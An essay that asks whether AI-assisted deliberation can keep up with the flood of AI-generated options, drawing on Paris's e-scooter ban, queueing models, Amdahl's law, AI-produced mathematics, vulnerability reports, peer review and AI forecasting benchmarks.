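# Can AI-Assisted Deliberation Keep Pace with AI-Generated Options?

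## What would it mean for deliberation to keep pace with new options?

Deliberation is how a group learns about an option, weighs the reasons for and against it, and reaches a decision its members can accept. An option is something people could newly do or adopt, such as a technology, a policy or a way of living. Parliaments, courts, drug regulators and referendums all do some of this deliberation, at speeds shaped by how often new options used to appear. AI systems that do research and engineering could produce many more options, while AI systems that sift evidence, forecast effects and help large groups talk could speed up deliberation. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (Lahlou, 2025) describes AI as both a cause of overload in people and institutions and a possible remedy for it. Overloaded institutions govern AI badly, which adds to the overload.

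Deliberation keeps pace when a society judges options at least as fast as they arrive, without lowering the quality of judgment or taking it away from people. Both conditions are needed because a committee could otherwise easily keep pace by approving every item unread or signing whatever an adviser drafted.

### Scooters in Paris

Rental electric scooters in Paris are a small but fairly complete example. The city was among the first to embrace them, in 2018, and banned them from 1 September 2023, according to DW's *Paris bids rental e-scooters 'adieu'* (2023). In those five years, Parisians went through all the stages of deliberation, though not in a neat order.

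*Noticing* an option means recognising that it calls for a judgment. This was easy with scooters, because people tripped over them, but a change in how banks score loan applications can go unnoticed by the public for years.

*Learning* about an option means finding out what it is and what it has done so far. In 2022, Paris recorded about 20 million trips on 15,000 rental scooters, and 459 accidents involving e-scooters or similar vehicles, three of them fatal. In a study the city commissioned from the consultancy 6T, 26% of scooter users said they had had an accident while riding, compared with 51% of riders of Vélib, the public bicycle scheme. Fortune (2023) contrasted that finding with a claim, made before the vote, that scooters had a far higher accident rate than bicycles. The survey doesn't settle which is more dangerous either, because people who ride more often have more chances to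 fall.

*Forecasting* means estimating what will happen if people adopt the option, restrict it or refuse it. Other places' experience helps. Tilburg University's *Rise in traffic accidents since introduction of shared e-scooters* describes a study of 93 cities in six European countries by Johannes Kasinger, Cannon Cloud and Simon Hess, which found that monthly accidents with injuries rose by about 8.2% in the average city after shared scooters arrived. France was not among the six countries, so a Parisian would still have had to guess how well the figure applied to Paris.

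Better figures cannot complete the stage of *weighing values*. One rider told DW how much she had liked going wherever she wanted without the stress of a car, while the deputy mayor for transport called the scooters' "anarchy" quite unbearable. They could have accepted every number above and still disagreed about the scooters.

*Agreeing* means arriving at a position that the group's members can live with, including those who lose. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes deliberation's long-standing promise of democratic legitimacy through reasoned public exchange. Paris reached a thin form of agreement when it asked voters only whether they were for or against self-service scooters. Of those who voted, 89% were against, but only about 103,000 of 1.38 million registered voters took part, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Parisians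 Vote to Ban For-Rent Electric Scooters*.

*Deciding* is the act that commits the group. Intelligent Transport's *Halting the progress of e-scooters* explains that the vote was formally advisory. The decision therefore belonged to the mayor, Anne Hidalgo, who favoured a ban and promised to carry out the result.

*Revising* after experience can happen before or after a final decision. France had already put scooters under its national highway code in 2019, and Paris had then cut the number of operators to three and capped the fleet at 15,000. The Next Web (2023) reports that problems persisted despite these rules, and that Madrid, by contrast, reversed an earlier ban in 2023.

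The formal process took under eight months. The mayor announced the vote on 14 January 2023, Parisians voted 78 days later, and the ban took effect 152 days after that. People spent the rest of the five years riding, complaining, counting accidents and trying out rules. Faster analysis might have shortened the learning and forecasting, but it would have done little to shorten the 78 days in which Parisians could hear the arguments. It could have replaced the years of experience only if the forecasts had been good enough and trusted enough.

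### A century in a decade

Five years is a tolerable time to spend deliberating about scooters, but it would be less tolerable if options arrived ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect roughly that pace in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), where they argue that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably bring about a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

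MacAskill and Moorhouse base their argument on growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. AI research effort, which they measure by the number of human researchers needed to match it, grows about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold and the stock of chips grows about 2.5-fold. Once AI effort matches human effort, the total grows at roughly the AI rate. More effort brings diminishing returns, because the easy discoveries are made first and researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Allowing for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to rise at least 600-fold over the ten years, or about one doubling a year. When they also account for slow experiments and scarce equipment, the requirement rises to about 10,000-fold. In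 their conservative scenario, effort rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

The allowance for experiments is the least well-supported number in the chain, because they assume it rather than derive it. It covers everything that thinking cannot speed up, from drug trials to pilot plants. Still, the conservative scenario leaves a margin of about a thousandfold above it, and they expect mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology to progress much faster than drug development.

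To show how a tenfold acceleration would affect decisions, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compresses the century from 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. On that timeline, people first walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and the first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, it would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

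If every process in history sped up by the same factor, the same events would happen in less time. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, for example, Kennedy's advisers would think ten times faster and Khrushchev's cables would arrive ten times sooner. Problems arise when technology speeds up and people don't, which has the same effect as keeping technology at its old speed and slowing people down. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a second scenario, in which the century from 1925 takes its normal hundred years but everyone is awake for only 1 hour 40 minutes a day, a tenth of the normal 16 hours 40 minutes. People would have a tenth of the time to understand the same number of developments.

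Slow institutions, as well as slow human thinking, can hold up deliberation. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example of a rigid schedule: the US Food and Drug Administration met to consider emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is a rule that requires the agency to publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days ahead, a period that better analysis would not shorten.

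MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to help people judge by checking claims and arguments, forecasting better than the best people, and advising on policy. They think its effect on collective reasoning will probably be positive overall. But they argue that human brains and institutional schedules will remain the bottleneck, and that learning by trial and error over human lifetimes will be too slow. One reason is that treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligent help would not necessarily shorten that by much. They add that leaders will still decide with the knowledge they already have, and may not learn fast enough once change is under way. Officials may also lack permission to use the best systems, distrust them, or follow only the advice they already find appealing.

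These are good reasons to expect a bottleneck, but they do not show how severe it is. The paper does not estimate what share of a deliberation's time people must supply, and that share determines whether AI advice makes judging two or fifty times as fast.

### The backlog

Simple arithmetic helps to frame the problem. A backlog is the stock of options that have arrived and that nobody has yet settled. It carries over from one year to the next:

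backlog next year = backlog this year + arrivals − options settled,

with a floor at zero. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, uses this rule for offices that review patents, court filings and scientific papers, and proves that the backlog grows without limit whenever average arrivals exceed what reviewers can handle.

Suppose a society settles ten major options a year, and the number arriving rises from ten a year to a hundred. After a decade, 900 options would be unsettled. By Little's law, a standard result about queues, the expected wait is the backlog divided by the rate at which it clears, so the next option to arrive would wait 90 years. If AI assistance let the society settle fifty a year, the backlog after a decade would be 500 and the wait ten years, and both would still be growing.

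A deliberating body that matches the average arrival rate of new options but has no slack will still have long queues. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team whose tasks arrive at random. Waiting time in the model contains the factor ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. This factor is 1 at half capacity, 9 at 90%, and 99 at 99%. When reviewers are short of time, their best policy in the model is to check fewer AI drafts and check them less thoroughly, so the queue may hold steady only because scrutiny has dropped. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) calls the gap between producing outputs and evaluating them a "consumption bottleneck", an idea that came from watching small research teams fall behind their own AI tools.

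Steady growth in arrivals is harder to meet than a single jump. Naito shows that if review work grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity by a constant amount, the work eventually exceeds capacity, however large the initial margin. With the work growing 30% a year, doubling the capacity of a fixed workforce delays the overload by 2.6 years, and quintupling it does so by about six years. Capacity must grow at the same percentage rate to avoid overload, and Naito thinks human reviewers cannot manage that.

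Delay is a bigger problem for a society than for a review office. A patent application has no effect while it waits, but an unsettled option often goes ahead by default, as scooters did, and people may have built their lives or businesses around it by the time a society considers it. Drugs are the exception, since most countries keep a new medicine off the market until a regulator approves it. Many new options need no collective judgment, because people settle most consumer products by choosing whether to buy them. The options that matter here are those that are consequential and hard to reverse.

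### The limit on speed-up

How much faster could AI make a single deliberation? Let h, the human share, be the fraction of a deliberation's time that only people can supply, measured before any AI help, and let AI do everything else k times as fast. The speed-up S is then

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much extra processors can speed up a program when part of it has to run in sequence. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) applies it to people working with AI agents, treating human judgment as the sequential part.

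Suppose a deliberation takes 100 days. People spend 20 of them reading, talking and voting, and the other 80 go to research and analysis, so h = 0.2. If AI does the research 100 times as fast, the 80 days shrink to 0.8, the total falls to 20.8 days, and S is about 4.8. Even infinitely fast research would save only another 0.8 days and bring S to 5, because people now account for 96% of the remaining time. With research at 0.8 days, cutting the human part from 20 days to 10 would bring S to about 9.3.

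| Human share h | S when k = 10 | S when k = 100 | Ceiling, 1/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Fitting a century into a decade requires a tenfold speed-up, which is impossible if h exceeds 0.1, however capable the AI. If k is 100, h can be at most about 0.09.

The formula is only as accurate as its value of h, which can change. Better briefings could lower h by letting people reach the same understanding in fewer hours. AI can also create human work, since somebody has to check its output. Bartolucci and Vivo find that AI relieves an overloaded team only if the time spent on review, plus the expected time repairing errors that slip through, is less than the time needed to do the job by hand. Some delays are not time spent thinking, such as the years a clinical trial takes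 to run. Liang leaves these out of the model and notes that they are additional, but in the formula they should be counted with h.

Liang also gives a reason to expect h to be large in the cases that matter. In Liang's model, people must supply every decision on which the AI cannot reliably predict what they want, and few people have formed a view on a really new option for an AI to predict. Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail because an AI could learn a person's intentions during the task and need steadily less guidance. Liang also notes that people need to inspect much less when a machine can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof, but no such check exists for weighing values.

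### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time one decision takes from start to finish, and throughput is the number of decisions a society can reach in a given time. Amdahl's law limits latency but not throughput, because different people can judge different options at once. Liang makes a similar point with Gustafson's law, a reply to Amdahl from within computing. Under that law, extra capacity that cannot finish one job much sooner can do many more jobs in the same time.

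A city could deliberate on many questions if small groups did the judging. Suppose each of Paris's 1.38 million registered voters gave ten hours a year to public questions, or 13.8 million hours in total. A citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of residents who study an issue, discuss it and make recommendations, might use 100 people for 40 hours each, so the city could staff 3,450 assemblies a year. If every voter instead had to spend two hours on each question, the same ten hours would cover only five questions. The number of questions a city can decide therefore depends heavily on how many people have to take part in a decision before the rest will accept it. The 7.5% turnout in the scooter vote suggests that voters already have too little attention for questions put to everyone.

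Judging options in parallel creates extra work because the options interact. A ruling on scooters changes the case for bicycle lanes, so somebody has to reconcile the two. In Liang's model of teams, where each person's output has to be reconciled with everyone else's, making AI agents ten times as productive cuts the shortest possible completion time only from 100 units to about 55, and the best team size falls from 100 people to 18. These numbers depend on values that Liang chose for illustration, but the direction of these effects is plausible for any group that must reach one consistent set of decisions.

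Whether throughput or latency matters depends on the option. Many small, separable questions require throughput, which more panels can provide. In the Cuban missile crisis, latency mattered because Kennedy faced a single decision with a deadline, and adding committees would not have given him more time.

Whether AI can speed up deliberation enough therefore depends on how small the human share can become in each stage, from noticing an option to revising the decision, and on how many decisions people can usefully make at the same time. The quickest way to shrink that share is to let AI do the weighing and agreeing as well as the research, but AI systems might then determine the content of decisions that people go on approving.

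## Is AI output already arriving faster than people can judge it?

Some fields already have the backlogs this arithmetic predicts. Mathematicians, software maintainers and conference reviewers have all received large amounts of AI output, and some have coped better than others.

### Mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and described 63% of the 372 as fully solved. An average result took around three hours of computing, which cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. On 20 November, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

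djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within the previous six months. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. At this pace, the remaining 68 would last only about another year, so the count partly reflects AI working through a stock of questions that mathematicians had built up over decades. Those mathematicians now have a different stock to work through, made up of solutions that few people have understood.

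*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they call solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They say a solution used to be the start of a long process. Mathematicians gave talks about it, argued over it and simplified it until a student could learn it from a textbook, and a few of the ideas eventually became tools that everyone uses. The medallists say this process takes time and depends on people talking to one another. They complain that companies rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work.

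The declaration contains no measurements, and its signatories have a professional stake in the matter, but other accounts are consistent with it. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts a dinner with colleagues on 24 November. They were still trying to process two companies' proofs of a major conjecture about the limits of computation when they learned that OpenAI had settled how fast computers can multiply large matrices, a question that dates from the late 1960s. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced four days earlier, already felt like old news.

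Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that mathematics had already outgrown what one person could understand before AI. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills thousands of pages written over decades, and no one mathematician can fully absorb it. He thinks it may take a community of mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, as it does with some human work. This is a good answer to the worry that no one person will understand a given proof, but a weaker one to the worry about speed, because mathematicians had decades for the classification, and OpenAI published 372 results in a day.

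### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians have kept up much better with checking whether the proofs are correct. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. The reader doesn't have to trust the author, human or machine, and checking a longer proof takes more computing rather than more reading.

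Writing a proof in this form was tedious expert work until the summer of 2026. In early September, Anthropic announced that a swarm of its AI agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing some 13 million lines of code. On 9 November, its researchers announced that the same job now takes 30 hours. A startup, Axiom Math, has since formalised the classification of finite simple groups and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while doing so.

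The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence, reports that the company's research system, using a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, accepted every step.

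Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, admitted that he had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He believed it partly because of the Lean certificate and partly because other experts had gone through it. Four researchers had already written an exposition for specialists, presumably helped by having settled a special case of the conjecture themselves in August.

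No one could learn from the certificate what the theorem meant. After the announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out one type of quantum speed-up, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist, and does not affect the well-known ones.

People also have to confirm that the formal statement Lean checked is the one mathematicians had in mind. This can be a small job. One of OpenAI's October results concerns the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Its paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is nine lines and uses a standard definition. Even so, when Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the collection matched the original problems.

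Most of the October results had no certificate. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete one at 42%, while Quanta Magazine reports about a third. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Such corrections are normal at the frontier of mathematics, but someone still had to find the faults.

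### Software flaws

Security researchers record software flaws in a public catalogue, which gives each one an identifier called a CVE. By 9 November 2026, the year's total had reached 93,450, nearly double the total for all of 2025. The 2026 count comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review of Anthropic's Project Glasswing by the researcher Patrick Garrity.

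Under Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives outside organisations access to its Mythos model so that they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and tracks them in a public ledger. A project's maintainers, who look after its code and are often volunteers, have to decide whether each reported flaw is real, how serious it is and what to change.

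In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic said it had found over 29,000 candidate flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, and that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate them. This first backlog formed before the reports left the company.

A second queue formed at the maintainers' end. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives Garrity's breakdown of the ledger as of 2 November. After removing duplicates and withdrawn entries, Garrity counted 217 flaws marked "fixed" and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck found that between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic's total findings rose by 11,813 and the number marked fixed rose by 15. At that rate, fixing the 4,866 reported flaws would take almost 49 years.

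That projection is surely too pessimistic, because the ledger is a poor record of repairs. VulnCheck's list has 442 CVEs that trace back to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, adds that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and quietly patch flaws in their own products without the fixes appearing in the ledger. It also argues that part of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a misreading of Anthropic's numbers. But even if the true number of fixes were ten times higher, 150 in eight weeks would still be small compared with nearly 12,000 new findings.

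Anthropic responded by letting maintainers do more of the sorting. It launched a scanner that projects can run themselves and sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had 45 reports from Anthropic by early November and had analysed 34 of them. His team had to spend time on 19 that were not vulnerabilities. Another six were real but of low severity, and nine still awaited a verdict. One project is a small sample, but 19 wrong out of 34 is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are genuine.

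AI can also write the repairs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, three researchers at the password-management company 1Password, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated flaws. They varied how much freedom the models had, how developers phrased the request and how accurate the supplied information was. A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved, and few did. Some closed only part of the hole, while others passed the tests but left the root cause in place. Newer models have since overtaken both of these, so the low success rate may not last, and six hard cases are weak evidence about routine bugs. But if a model writes patches faster than engineers can review them, the backlog will shift from writing patches to reviewing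 them.

### Peer review

Scientific conferences rely on volunteers to read submissions and recommend which to accept. *Flooded Zones Part 2* (2026), an essay on systems that AI overloads with material, describes how AI made both papers and reviews easier to produce, so more papers of lower quality reached an already overstretched system.

Nature reported in November 2025 that the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning meeting, had drawn 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews. If each review took three hours, reviewers would have needed over 227,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work for one person. Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, classified about 21% of the reviews as entirely AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but even half that share would be thousands of reviews.

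The maintainers' backlog is visible, but a count of papers awaiting review would not have revealed the conference's problem. The conference received its reviews, but for some papers a model had done the judging in a reviewer's name.

### Where checking keeps up

In these cases, checking keeps up when a machine can test whether the output is correct, but falls behind when a person has to understand the output, rank it against other demands or act on it.

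Software security complicates this, since much of it can be tested mechanically. A computer can confirm that an input crashes a program, but it can't as easily confirm that the crash matters, because that depends on who could supply the input and what they would gain by it. Of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knows of only two that attackers have exploited. Maintainers would have a short list if they could identify the few dangerous flaws, but that is the hard part. The 1Password experiment also shows that a patch can pass every test and still be wrong if nobody wrote a test for what matters. Lean avoids this problem because a theorem's statement fully describes what the proof has to establish.

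The boundary can also shift quickly. In 2013, Harald Helfgott claimed a proof that every odd number greater than five is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages, too long for most people to check. A machine had verified it by 10 November 2026. A sceptic could reasonably expect the same to happen to security reports and perhaps to scientific papers, but mathematics already had an exact definition of a correct proof and lacked the labour to put 500 pages into that form. Nobody has such a definition of which flaw is worth fixing first, and AI labour won't produce one unless people agree on what they want to protect.

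People can sometimes understand a new result quickly. Specialists had an exposition of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof ready by the time Aaronson wrote about it, two days after the public announcement, though they had a head start and focused on a single result. The problem is mainly throughput, because many results need such specialists at once. More mathematicians would help, and better AI explanations might too.

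### From proofs to options

A proof differs greatly from an option that a society must judge. It is true whether or not anyone accepts it, it leaves no one living with a decision that went against them, and it does little harm while unread. Its consequences for most people come later, through what others build on it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 could do new things with them, some of them useful. He noted that people could also leave that understanding to AI. Options might then appear without the slow stage of human understanding that now delays them.

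A bug report is closer to a public proposal. It calls for action, competes with other reports for limited attention and can do harm if it waits, and a repair may upset users who relied on the old behaviour. But everyone involved wants the software to be secure, whereas people in the Paris scooter dispute disagreed about what the streets were for. If maintainers fall behind even when they share a goal, a public that also has to settle its goals should find it harder to keep up.

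A society may well cope better than volunteer software projects do. A few volunteers maintain code that millions use, but a government that cared about the backlog could pay for more reviewers. The number of reports or proofs also overstates the burden, because most of them, like most consumer products, need no public decision.

### The case that options arrive slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would deny that such options will arrive in large numbers very soon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish the invention of a method from the development of products based on it, individuals' adoption of those products, and diffusion, in which organisations and whole economies reorganise around the technology. AI may greatly speed up invention, but they argue that diffusion moves only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change.

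Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as a historical example. Nearly forty years passed between Edison's first central generating station and a visible gain in productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods. They expect AI to spread especially slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a medical-records company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed two-thirds of the cases. Hospitals that learn from this will adopt the next tool more slowly. Even where the stakes are lower, Narayanan and Kapoor find that people use AI less intensively than the headline figures suggest. In a 2024 survey, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

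They have since defended and qualified the view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explained that "normal" does not mean unimportant, and that releasing a product does not by itself change what people do. For example, almost a year after OpenAI launched models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users were using them on a given day. Later that year, they wrote a joint statement with their best-known opponents, the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that AI systems will behave like a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", roughly AI that can do nearly everything people can. They also agreed that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon such systems will exist.

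The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Invention has sped up faster than most people expected, at least in mathematics, and the immediate practical effects have been slight, about as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Glasswing also fits their view, since the model found thousands of flaws while repairs went only as fast as maintainers could make them. But a flaw can do harm without anyone adopting it. Once an attacker finds it, everyone who runs the software is exposed, including the most cautious institutions, and defence is the slow part of the process. Few of the flaws credited to Anthropic have been used in attacks, which is reassuring, though the count covers only seven months and one company's finds.

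Slow adoption is also not necessarily a reason for calm, because it can result from slow evaluation. If hospitals hold back new tools while they work out which ones are safe, the tools reach the wards slowly, the backlog of tools to evaluate grows, and patients go without any that would have helped. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century's progress in a decade is about invention, so it could be right even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about diffusion.

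Whether a backlog of unjudged options is dangerous depends on whether people can use them before anyone has judged them, as they could with the Paris scooters but not with unapproved drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where an institution must approve an option before anyone can use it. It is weaker where a company or a single user can go ahead without asking, and would be weaker still if AI systems became able to do the slow work of adoption themselves, such as redesigning a firm's procedures or retraining its staff.

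## How much can AI speed up analysis and forecasting?

When people can adopt an option before anyone has judged it, they live with its effects for as long as the analysis takes. Analysts have to work out what the option is, what it would probably do, and how it compares with the alternatives. For the Paris scooters, that meant counting trips and accidents and estimating how many injuries a ban or a milder measure, such as a smaller fleet, would prevent. Much of this work is forecasting, which is the part of analysis where AI's speed and quality are easiest to compare with people's, because researchers regularly score AI forecasters against the best human ones.

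### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that guides it through research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines the steps in one of the best systems, from the company Cassi AI. The system breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries for them, retrieves documents, and discards any that are irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make their own forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a single probability.

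Developers can also calibrate a system. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If the events to which a system gave a 70% chance happened 80% of the time, its developers can raise its future 70% forecasts to 80%. They need a long record of settled questions to do this.

In July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander tried an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch, as he describes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections, and he asked how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, the system gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources. Its reasons included that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that few people would probably bother to use nasal sprays regularly to prevent a mild illness. A rival system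 from the company Preseen gave 8.8%. Alexander also asked a human superforecaster, one of a small group of people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and she gave 5–10%.

A team of superforecasters would have needed weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars. Two weeks is about 4,000 times as long as five minutes.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts this fast are useful only if they are accurate, and the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another AI system, defines it as the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For n forecasts, the score is the average:

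Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to an event that happens, 30% to one that doesn't, and 60% to another that doesn't. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and the score is their average, about 0.16. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, someone who says 70% can expect to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Someone who exaggerates to 90% can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as always saying 50%. Even a forecaster who knew the exact odds would average 0.21 on such questions, because the outcomes would still be uncertain. A Brier score therefore means little without another forecaster's score on the same questions.

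### AI against the best human forecasters

The Institute's ForecastBench uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so models cannot have seen the answers in training, as the research group Epoch AI points out. A program generates some of the questions from statistics such as share prices and economic indicators. Others come from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists scores published in 2024: 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 for the best model. That model had access to the crowd's forecast, and the best score without it was 0.136.

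By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. If the best of these systems, Cassi's, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap like the observed one about 41% of the time. On the market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI system the Institute had seen rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. However, the Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate how they would do on newer questions.

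Market questions are also a weak test of independent judgment, because ForecastBench gives entrants the market price and they can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entrants with the prices they saw. Among those with enough settled questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* puts superforecasters well ahead on market questions, with a Brier score of 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI. But Good Judgment is a superforecasting firm with a stake in the answer, and its figures predate Cassi's July result.

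Tests on past events have a different flaw, because a system that searches the web may find an article reporting the outcome. *AIA Forecaster* reports parity with superforecasters on questions that had already been settled, and *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting website Metaculus, gives the system's score as 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111. The system's developers found leaked outcomes in 1.65% of search results.

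Metaculus avoids both problems in its own tournaments. Professionals and AI bots forecast the same live questions, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. In the table, a score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

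| Tournament | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Two equally good teams would differ by at least as much as the summer margin about 93% of the time. The professionals still took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Pooling more bots lowered the team's score, to −12.08 with all 274, so averaging helps only when the forecasters are good.

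Results from the Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete directly, are similar. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places on 20 August, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, so he isn't neutral, but a year earlier he had written that the best models could not compete with the best people.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They think most of the remaining error comes from chance, which even a forecaster who knew the exact odds could not avoid. The results so far are consistent with this, since AI systems have matched the best human forecasters but not clearly beaten them. Even if AI never got any better, a society short of forecasts would gain a great deal, because it could have thousands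 of forecasts for the price of one.

### Questions that forecasts answer badly

These tests mostly use questions about familiar kinds of events that resolve within weeks or months. Alexander doubts that the same systems would outdo thoughtful people on long-term or very strange questions. The forecasters gave three similar answers to his question about colds, but they read much the same evidence and could share the same mistake, and nobody will find out before 2040. Developers can't calibrate a system on such questions without waiting decades for a record to build up.

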